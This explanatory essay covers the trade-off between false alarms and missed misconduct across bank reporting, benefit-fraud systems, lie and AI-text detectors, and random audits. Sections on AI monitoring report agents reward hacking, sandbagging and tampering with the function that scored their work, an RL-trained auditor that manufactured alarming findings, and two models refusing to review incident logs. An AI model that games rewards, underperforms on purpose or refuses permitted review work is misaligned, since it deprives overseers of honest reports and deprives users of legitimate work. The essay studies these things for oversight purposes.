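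The rule gives less extreme results for ordinary misconduct. If each miss costs €5,000, reading every flag from the monitor with the 1% false positive rate is not quite worthwhile, because it would cost about €500,000 in wasted reviews and prevent €450,000 of harm. Reading only the higher-scoring half might well save more than it costs.

To apply the rule, the developer needs the probability that a run involves misconduct, and most monitor scores aren't probabilities. If one run in 10,000 involves misconduct, a score of 9 out of 10 could easily mean a 1% chance of it. The developer can find the actual chance only by checking what fraction of past runs with that score involved misconduct, which takes a lot of labelled runs when misconduct is so rare.

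The threshold should account for possible harm to the person or agent wrongly flagged, as well as the reviewer's time. The National Research Council describes agencies having to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chances of catching one spy.

The rule also assumes that each false flag does the same harm, however many others there are. If Axelsson is right about security officers, that assumption fails, because the ten-thousandth false flag costs €50 of someone's time and also makes the reviewer a little more likely to dismiss a real one.

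### Banks that report too much

The organisation that sets the threshold doesn't always pay for both errors. When a bank files a suspicious activity report on an innocent customer, the bank pays for the paperwork and the government pays for the investigation. But if the bank fails to report a launderer, it may be fined. In 2004 and 2005 the US authorities fined Arab Bank $24 million, Riggs Bank $25 million and AmSouth $50 million for not reporting, while nobody fined banks for reporting too much. By the cost rule, a bank in this position should set a very low threshold.

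*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) models a bank that reports suspicious transfers to the government. For each transfer, the bank gets a high or low signal that is right more often than not. The bank can't convey how suspicious it is, so the government sees only whether there is a report, and then decides how much effort to spend investigating.

Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are money laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. It will be high for 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 of the legal ones. If the bank reports only the transfers with a high signal, the government gets 1,080 reports, and 8.3% of them are about laundering. Of the 8,920 transfers with a low signal, only 10 (0.11%) are laundering.

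Now suppose that a report costs the bank €100 and that the government catches one in ten of the launderers whom the bank doesn't report. If the fine is *F*, failing to report a transfer exposes the bank to an expected fine of

8.3% × 10% × *F* if the signal is high

0.11% × 10% × *F* if the signal is low

The bank will report transfers with a high signal once the fine exceeds about €12,000, and the others too once it exceeds about €890,000. The government will then receive reports on all 10,000 transfers, 1% of which are laundering, and the reports won't help it identify which ones. The abstract of Takáts's 2011 version describes this problem as "more reports can mean less information".

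Fines can also be too low. Banks must spend money on monitoring before they have anything worth reporting, and they wouldn't do so without some threat of a fine. Takáts therefore recommends moderate fines, possibly combined with a fee for each report. The fee would make banks pay for diluting the value of everyone else's reports.

Takáts's model seems to contradict the cost rule, because it implies that the fine should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that stays silent is already more likely to be caught. In the example, if the government caught two in ten unreported launderers, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of about €450,000 instead of €890,000. The cost rule still holds for someone who bears the losses from both errors, but that doesn't mean a government should use the threat of fines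 to make a bank apply it.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that the government sees only whether a report exists. If each report came with a reliable score, investigators could start with the highest scores, and extra low-scoring reports would do much less damage. But this would work only if banks scored honestly, and a bank afraid of fines might mark everything as urgent.

### Do banks really cry wolf?

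Takáts offers evidence from the United States, which introduced suspicious activity reports in 1996. Fines rose over the following decade, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Yet prosecutions for money laundering fell, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Regulators also complained of "defensive filing", or reporting a transfer mainly to avoid blame. In one well-publicised case, a bank reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

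All this fits the model, but it isn't strong evidence. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. The estimates of money laundering, usually 2% to 5% of the world economy, are so rough that they could hardly show whether it was rising or falling. The complaints about defensive filing are more convincing, because they concern the banks' motives directly.

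Two groups of researchers have since studied Italy, with different results. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement and less on fixed criteria. The reform was meant to reduce pointless reports, but the paper concludes that false positives probably increased and that misses decreased.

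They couldn't observe the misses, however, so they inferred the decrease from a theoretical model. They also assumed that the financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives the reports, never wrongly dismissed one. If the unit sometimes dismissed reports of real launderers, some of the reports they counted as false positives were correct.

By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used detailed inspection records to compare how reporting changed at Italian banks that the authorities had inspected and at banks they hadn't. Inspections led to more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a national trend, because anything that affected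 all banks equally would cancel out.

The Italian finding doesn't refute Takáts's model, in which pressure helps up to a point, because it makes banks monitor properly, and does harm beyond it. The inspected banks may have been below that point. A bank might also learn from an inspection what a good report looks like, which it wouldn't learn from a fine.

Countries also seem to differ. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues cite earlier research that found fewer and better reports in the Netherlands after a similar reform, while in the United States the number of reports rose and their quality fell. Heavy penalties can therefore lead to far more reports, but more reports don't always mean worse ones. The US evidence is about 20 years old and the data behind the Italian "crying wolf" result end in 2012, so neither is strong evidence of how banks report now.

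AI systems can respond to one-sided incentives in much the same way. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

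The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, which made the reward harder to exploit. They also had to include target models with nothing to find, or false positives would rise. In their best configuration, half of the training used such models. This had a similar effect to Takáts's reporting fee, because the auditor now lost something by raising a false alarm. A developer who judges a monitor only by the misconduct it catches should expect it to flag too much.

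### Newer monitors and the same problem

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), Hall and Thompson reran METR's monitoring tests on its labelled transcripts with newer models. They had been struck by METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse them.

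Hall and Thompson tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with two models from METR's original test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. The researchers could probably have avoided the refusals by changing the prompt, but they wanted to keep it close to METR's.

At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every model flagged one easy case, in which an agent had tampered with the function that scored its work. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 98% recall for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

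METR's best results a year earlier were 87% and 78%. At least part of the rise on reward hacking must come from differences between the two tests rather than from better models, because METR had tested GPT-5 too. On sandbagging, which METR had prompted, a year of progress in AI seems to have made little difference.

False alarms are the bigger obstacle. OpenTools gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. The first table in this section has a precision of 0.2% at the same false positive rate, and the difference is almost entirely due to the base rate. With a 5% false positive rate and the recall figures above, three false alarms for every two catches implies that between 3% and 5% of runs involved misconduct.

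METR warns against using its dataset to estimate how common misconduct is, because of how it selected the runs. For minor misconduct by coding agents, a rate of a few percent may be close. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of public sessions. Sabotage is surely much rarer, and OpenAI found none in five months of monitoring its own coding agents. If one run in 10,000 involved sabotage, a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would raise about 500 false alarms for every real catch.

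Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The distinction makes sense, because an estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are correct. If the monitor's error rates are known, the share of runs that it flags is

*f* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*q*

and solving for the base rate gives

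*b* = (*f* − *q*) / (*r* − *q*)

If a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 6.7% of runs, then the share of runs that contain misconduct is *b* = (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%. A developer can calculate this without reading any of the flags, and could use it to compare this month's agents with last month's.

This estimate is accurate only if the assumed false positive rate is. If the true false positive rate were 4.5%, the estimate should be 2.6%, and if it were 5.5%, the estimate should be 1.4%. That is precise enough for a developer who wants to know whether cheating is common. But if the base rate of misconduct were 0.01%, the monitor would flag 5.01% of runs, and the same half-point error could produce an estimate of 0.6%, about sixty times too high, or a negative number. Unless people check the flags, a developer can use a monitor with a 5% false positive rate to measure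 common misconduct, but not to find out whether sabotage happens once in 10,000 runs or never.

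## Reviewing flags, and what happens to the wrongly accused

When misconduct is rare, most of the flags from even a good detector are false, so innocent people depend on whoever reviews the flags. A reviewer, like a second detector, helps most by using information that the first detector lacked, as the investigator does by phoning the cardholder about the laptop in São Paulo. Reviewers also need enough time to examine each flag and the authority to dismiss it.

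Organisations can easily make dismissing a flag harder than accepting it. Before Michigan automated its search for unemployment benefit fraud, a consulting firm advised that an examiner should review each decision the software recommended. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. Agreeing would therefore have been quicker. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive.

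### Deferring to the machine and tiring of it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A benefits officer who receives a risk score without an explanation has much less information to check it against than these radiologists, who could see the whole image and knew how to read it.

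Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people who see too many false alarms stop responding to real ones. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that about 90% of participants in a laboratory task responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy for a reviewer who can't tell which flags are real, because checking a random quarter of them will uncover only about a quarter of the misconduct.

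Jessica Ancker and colleagues saw something similar in real clinics in 2017. Doctors and nurses became about 30% less likely to accept a software reminder with each extra reminder they received during a patient's visit. (This was not an experiment, and visits that trigger many reminders may differ in other ways.)

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers have much the same task when only 1% of a monitor's flags are correct.

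### How a lie detector changes people's readiness to accuse

Most people are reluctant to call someone a liar. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024) tests whether an algorithm's verdict changes that. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues paid people to write true and false statements about their weekend plans, then used the statements to train an algorithm that judged 67% of statements correctly. It caught 81% of the lies but also called 47% of the true statements lies.

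Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read one statement, knowing that half of the statements were lies, and earned £0.50 for a correct verdict. An accusation could cost the writer a £2 bonus. The judges were in four groups of 510. The table gives results for three of the groups and for the algorithm alone, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Who decided | Accusations | Lies caught (of 255) | Honest writers accused (of 255) |
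|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with no algorithm | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Judges who always saw the algorithm's verdict | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Judges who could buy the verdict for £0.05 | 162 | 83 | 79 |
| The algorithm alone | 326 | 206 | 120 |

Access to the algorithm raised the number of accusations by more than half, but judges who always saw its verdict caught more than twice as many lies as judges without it and accused only three more honest writers. Judges without it were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

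Only 31% of the judges who could buy the algorithm's verdict did so, but they deferred to it far more than judges who saw it automatically. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the buyers made the accusation, compared with 40% of the judges who saw it automatically.

The fourth group tested whether buyers were simply more suspicious people. Participants were offered the same purchase, but those who chose to buy were then told that the verdict was unavailable. These would-be buyers accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% for the others in their group, a difference that could be chance. Seeing the verdict therefore seems to account for most of the buyers' extra accusations, at least among people who trusted the algorithm enough to pay for it. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let accusers shift some of the responsibility onto it.

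Unlike these judges, a fraud investigator could ask questions or check whether the weekend trip happened. The lies were also far more common than most misconduct is, which lowered the share of accusations that were false.

### Four benefit systems

Governments have used automated flags to stop benefits and demand repayments on a large scale. The table compares four cases, only one of which involved machine learning.

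| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | UK child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Machine learning for some cases, officials' suspicions for others | Data matching and averaging | Data matching and fixed rules | Data matching |
| Inference | Fraud, from risk scores, links to a suspect agency or small paperwork errors | Debt, from yearly income spread evenly | Fraud, from mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires | Emigration, from travel records |
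| Who checked | Tax officials | Usually nobody | Nobody in 64% of cases | Staff, mostly after payments had stopped |
| What the accused had to prove | That they had met every condition | What they had earned years earlier | That the finding was wrong, within 30 days | That they lived in the UK |
| Errors | About 26,000 parents | About 470,000 debts | About 44,000 of 62,784 findings | About 14,400 of 23,700 closed cases |
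| Money returned | At least €30,000 per recognised victim | A$751 million in refunds under a larger settlement | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | Missed payments, plus £3,200 in compensation |

Most of the harm from Robodebt came from one faulty calculation. The Australian government took people's yearly income from tax records, averaged it across every fortnight, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed.

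Before 2016, a similar comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious. The new system could send 20,000 debt notices a week. People who disputed a notice had to find payslips, sometimes from longer ago than the tax office had told them to keep records.

By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million. Two months later it accepted in court that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and then had to refund nearly everything it had collected. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

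Michigan's system, MiDAS, made a similar calculation. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes in another ruling how, when an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software divided the wages equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. A worker who earned $5,200 in four weeks and was then laid off would seem to have earned $400 in each of the nine weeks without work.

A mismatch like this might justify asking about someone's earnings, but MiDAS also used it to accuse people of fraud. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and recorded fraud if nobody answered within 10 or 14 days. Some answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The software had no way to establish intent. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

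One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, had stopped claiming benefits by the time the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she didn't reply. A year later the agency ruled that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She learned the full amount from a credit report while preparing for bankruptcy, although she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

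IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* gives the results of a later review. Of the 40,195 findings the software made by itself, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 made with some human involvement.

Human review did not necessarily halve the error rate, since the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Staff who decided cases themselves also applied the same rules as the software, so they too had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

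"Wrong" here also refers only to the finding of fraud. The claimant may still have owed money. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, admitted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people by 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). That averages about $520 each, which doesn't cover what some of them lost. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes and cars, went bankrupt, or still fail credit checks. A court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 of them in January 2024, almost nine years after the lawsuit began.

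From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model, trained on past cases, to score benefit applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used Dutch citizenship as a factor, and that officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications got no explanation of the scores. Without an explanation, a reviewer can't check whether an application was flagged for a good reason.

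But officials caused much of the harm without using the model. An anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and assumed, with no figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were fraudulent. It classified 317 clients of an agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, almost all of them dual citizens, although visits to the agency's childminders had found no evidence of fraud.

A missing signature could also force a family to repay a whole year's benefit or more, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this strict approach until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

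### The UK's travel records

The most recent and best-documented case is from the UK. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family can claim from a child's birth until the child turns 16 without having to confirm that it still lives in the country. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot that checked claimants against Home Office travel records to find people who appeared to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

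These records are mainly the passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they include people who never boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC knew about this weakness. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records first and dropped the case if the claimant still seemed to be working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches.

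HMRC moved that check to the end of the process when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why. The experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements. Employees made the change at a workshop, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

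HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped each family's payments immediately. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Some people in Northern Ireland had flown out from a local airport and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the records contained no return journey. Of the 826 people in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry, 744 (90%) were eligible.

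The overall error rate is harder to determine. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants, or about 72%, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Some of them later turned out to be ineligible. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament in a September 2026 letter that claimants had been confirmed as eligible in about 14,400 of the 23,700 closed cases, or 61%.

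The real figure could be higher still, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply. By the end of December HMRC had found only 1,000 claimants ineligible, but by February it had found 9,600. Many of the 8,600 added after December probably hadn't answered, and some may have been living in the UK all along. This is a milder version of what Michigan did, since HMRC concluded only that these people weren't entitled to the money, not that they had lied.

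### AI-text detectors in education

Teachers who suspect that a student used AI to write an essay face a harder problem than HMRC did, because a finished essay contains no independent record of who wrote it, whereas a family can prove where it lives.

Early detectors of AI-generated text were especially unfair to people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many of these detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

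The best detectors have since become much more accurate. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several in 2025 and found that the best commercial one, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing as AI-generated or missed AI-generated text, while an older open-source detector did far worse. A school's risk of accusing an innocent student therefore depends heavily on which detector it uses.

Some people are also very good at spotting AI-written text. Jenna Russell and colleagues reported in 2025 that five people who often used AI for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles when they decided by majority vote. They did far better than the judges who tried to spot lies about weekend plans. A human reviewer with the right experience can therefore add a lot, though few schools could get five such people to read every suspicious essay.

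The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. ABC News in Australia reported in 2025 that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over notes and browsing histories to defend themselves, and some waited months for their results. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. The dismissal rate is only a rough guide to the number of wrongful accusations, because a dismissed case doesn't prove that the student was innocent, and a student who couldn't find old drafts may have lost a case unfairly. Some students now change how they write to avoid being flagged.

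### The case for automated flagging

Governments still have reason to use automated flags rather than rely on people alone. HMRC estimates that child benefit fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, and before it had the travel data it had no reliable way to find claimants who had left the country without saying so. In the pilot, 61% of its enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% for its other child benefit checks. From those results, HMRC expected to save £14 for every pound spent, well above the government's usual minimum of £3. The expansion was badly run but still saved an estimated £60 million.

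Those estimates leave out what innocent families lost because of the scheme. The savings are still substantial, but Marks now expects them to fall short of the roughly £350 million originally forecast for five years. Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called the scheme "a promising way of reducing fraud and error" but criticised how HMRC had managed it.

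Human investigators also make many mistakes. The Dutch anti-fraud team decided without an algorithm that hundreds of parents with dual citizenship were fraudsters. A fixed rule at least treats the same facts in the same way, and an auditor can test it on thousands of old cases before anyone uses it. Michigan could have discovered that its averaging was wrong by testing it on a few hundred people whose weekly wages it already knew.

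Automation is dangerous because it lets an agency make the same mistake far more often. In one working hour, Robodebt could wrong as many people as a caseworker who misunderstood averaging could have wronged in a year, perhaps a few hundred.

### Protecting the accused

The most useful safeguard is probably to delay any penalty until someone has reviewed the case. Since HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove they are eligible before payments stop. HMRC has also gone back to checking payroll records first, and has excluded from the checks people in Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic.

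By late July HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases, and almost half of the claimants were ineligible. The final share of ineligible claimants may be higher, because in 2025, too, the first cases to close were mostly those of eligible people. Even if half of the new flags are wrong, an innocent family now has to deal with a letter instead of losing its child benefit. Child benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so paying an ineligible family for four more weeks costs HMRC only about £108, which it can try to recover.

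Sometimes an organisation has to act on a flag before reviewing it. A bank has to block a stolen card quickly, and a developer may need to stop an AI agent mid-task. The organisation can still review the flag soon afterwards and undo the action if the flag was wrong.

Accused people also need to see the evidence. Michigan's questionnaire left out the facts behind the accusation and didn't warn claimants that not responding would count as fraud. The consulting firm had recommended including both. People who are told only that a computer found a discrepancy have to guess what to disprove. If the notice said "you took a flight on 3 March and we have no record of your return", they could answer with a ferry ticket. Showing the evidence may help real fraudsters a little, but an agency with evidence of fraud can usually share it without revealing how its detector works.

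An appeal is useful only if people find out in time that they need one. Michigan claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative judge, an appeal commission and finally the state courts. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* records that a federal appeal court listed these steps in 2023, when it ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. But claimants had only 30 days to start, and many didn't learn of the finding until later. Mendyk's questionnaires and notices went to an address where she no longer lived. An agency could reduce such errors by trying again when post is returned or a message goes unanswered, instead of treating either as evidence of guilt.

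People who clear their names may still get little compensation. HMRC repaid the benefits it had withheld, but by April 2026 it had compensated only 51 people, with an average payment of £63. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress. The Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (September 2026) called for an independent body to run all government compensation schemes, so that victims wouldn't have to rely on the organisation that had harmed them. In the committee's survey, which covered several other schemes, 76% of respondents found claiming distressing or retraumatising, though people with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond.

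### What the law requires

Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer has identified. This rule would have prevented the 40,195 automatic findings, but having a staff member approve each one in a few seconds might satisfy it.

The UK has meanwhile expanded automated checks. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act became law in December 2025 and is partly in force. It allows the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most working-age benefits, to make banks identify accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings or has been abroad too long to qualify. The department issued its first such notice in October 2026. It can also take what people owe it straight from their bank accounts without a court order.

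The legal reform charity Justice objects that the department can obtain financial information about people it has no reason to suspect. The department says that a person, not a computer, will make any decision about someone's benefits. At HMRC, people also made the final decisions, but after the payments had stopped, which suggests that the timing of a decision matters as much as who makes it.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits or has to repay them. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and override it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

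The Act would cover a model like the Dutch one, which learned from past cases. It isn't meant to cover software that only applies rules people wrote, so Robodebt, MiDAS and HMRC's travel check would probably fall outside it, although together they produced far more false accusations than the Dutch model did.

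## Estimating how much misconduct goes unflagged

An organisation gets hardly any feedback on the misconduct its system misses, because people who get away with something keep quiet. It gets some feedback on false alarms because wrongly accused people complain, and such complaints helped to expose Robodebt and MiDAS. To find out the system's recall, the organisation has to look for misconduct among the cases the system did not flag.

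### Outcomes known only for some cases

Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the outcome is known only for cases that someone chose to investigate. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases them. If judges jail everyone who seems nervous, no one can tell from the records whether nervous defendants would have come back.

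The paper proposes a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and one releases 90 out of 100 while the other releases 70. Researchers use an algorithm to choose which 20 of the lenient judge's 90 should have been jailed. The court knows what all 90 did after their release, so the researchers can check whether the remaining 70 caused less trouble than the 70 the strict judge released.

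Contraction gives no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. The equivalent group in flagging is the cases that no investigator opens, which usually make up almost all cases.

Evaluations of new AI systems have the same difficulty. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating such a system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve on. For example, a bank that tests a new fraud detector on its investigated payments is using payments that the old detector chose.

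### When attention produces its own evidence

Selective labels do more harm when an organisation uses them to decide where to look next. Suppose a company's reviewers read 100 transcripts a month from two teams, split in proportion to the misconduct already confirmed in each. Agents misbehave in 10% of each team's transcripts, but in their first few readings the reviewers happened to find six cases in team A and four in team B.

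The reviewers therefore read 60 transcripts from A and 40 from B, and find six cases in A's and four in B's. This brings the totals to 12 and 8, so they split the next month's reading 60 to 40 again. After a year the records hold 78 cases from A and 52 from B, which looks like solid evidence that A's agents are worse. The reviewers could avoid this mistake by dividing the cases they find by the number of transcripts they read, which gives 10% for both teams.

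*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop mathematically for software that sends police patrols to two districts. If the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends only on the starting records and early luck. When each district starts with one recorded incident, a split of 95 to 5 is as likely as an even one.

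If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, but this would take a very long time. If each district starts with ten recorded incidents, the second would have roughly 61% of the records after 24,000 patrols, compared with its true 52% share of crime. When the real difference is this small, early luck probably matters more than the runaway effect.

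Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the patrols go. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the first district should get 47.6% of patrols, but it gets 46.4% if residents' reports have half the weight in the data and 29% if they have only 5%. Card issuers are in the better position, since cardholders report most fraud themselves, but AI developers are probably closer to the 5% case.

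### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate misses is to investigate a random sample of cases. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 out of a million transcripts and reviewers confirm 500 of the flags. They then read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts and find two cases of misconduct. At that rate, the unflagged transcripts contain about 2,000 misses, so recall is about 500 / 2,500, or 20%.

Two cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 67%. Reviewers can narrow it by reading more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold, as long as they give each one less weight in the total. But if misconduct is as rare as one case in 10,000, they may read thousands of transcripts without finding any.

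Tax authorities have used random audits on a large scale. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 105,167 random audits of US tax returns for 2006 to 2013. The audits oversampled high earners, so the researchers weighted the results to match the population. Auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income, whether deliberately or by mistake. The rate was 4% to 5% across most of the income range but only 0.6% among the top 0.01% of earners.

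The random audits greatly underestimated evasion by the richest taxpayers. They suggested that the top 0.01% had evaded less than 0.05% of their taxes. Each year the tax agency also audited about 17% of this group outside the random programme, mostly because it expected to find something. Those audits alone showed that the group had evaded at least 1.2% of its taxes, even if everyone else in it had paid in full.

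One reason was that the random auditors rarely found hidden foreign accounts. Guyton and colleagues identified 98 people who joined a disclosure programme for offshore tax evaders after a random audit had covered their reporting of foreign accounts. The auditors had flagged fewer than five of them. This somewhat understates the auditors' success, because people they caught had less reason to join later. But in the full random sample, too, auditors detected offshore evasion far less often than people later disclosed it.

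Private businesses were the other big gap. Auditors usually checked whether the owner had correctly copied the business's profit onto a personal tax return, but not whether the business had reported the right profit. Separate random audits of one common type of private business found that about 20% of net income was unreported.

The US tax agency tries to correct for missed evasion by comparing examiners. If some find much more evasion than others on similar returns, the others are probably missing some. This correction helps raise the official estimate of unreported income to 11%. It does little to account for evasion that even the best examiners overlook.

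Random selection prevents an organisation from looking only where it already suspects something, but it doesn't make auditors better at recognising misconduct. If an AI agent fails a test on purpose and its transcript looks like an honest failure, an auditor who reviews that transcript will still pass it.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Sometimes an outside event makes people look much harder at one group. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the accounting scandal at its client Enron. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts. Journalists were also looking for similar frauds, as were investors betting on a fall in share prices.

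The inference starts from a simple identity:

share of firms caught = share committing fraud × chance that a fraud is caught

Researchers can observe only the left-hand side. Suppose, though, that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other firms, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients. Then the share of former clients caught equals the true share committing fraud, and

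chance that a fraud is normally caught = share of other firms caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only frauds that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December 2001, too early for the new scrutiny to have deterred them. Auditors exposed 21 such frauds. The published ratio implies that seven were among the former clients (2.0%) and 14 among the others (0.58%), so the chance of being caught was 0.58 / 2.0, or 29%.

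Seven firms is a small sample. The researchers also looked at 168 restatements, in which companies corrected their published accounts for reasons other than clerical errors, and got a figure of 34%. The best estimate, which pools the two measures, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This means that for every fraud detected in normal times, about two were not. The researchers combined this figure with the detected frauds to estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

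If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal detection rate is lower than the estimated 33%. For example, if the scrutiny exposed only 80% of frauds at the former clients, that rate would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound.

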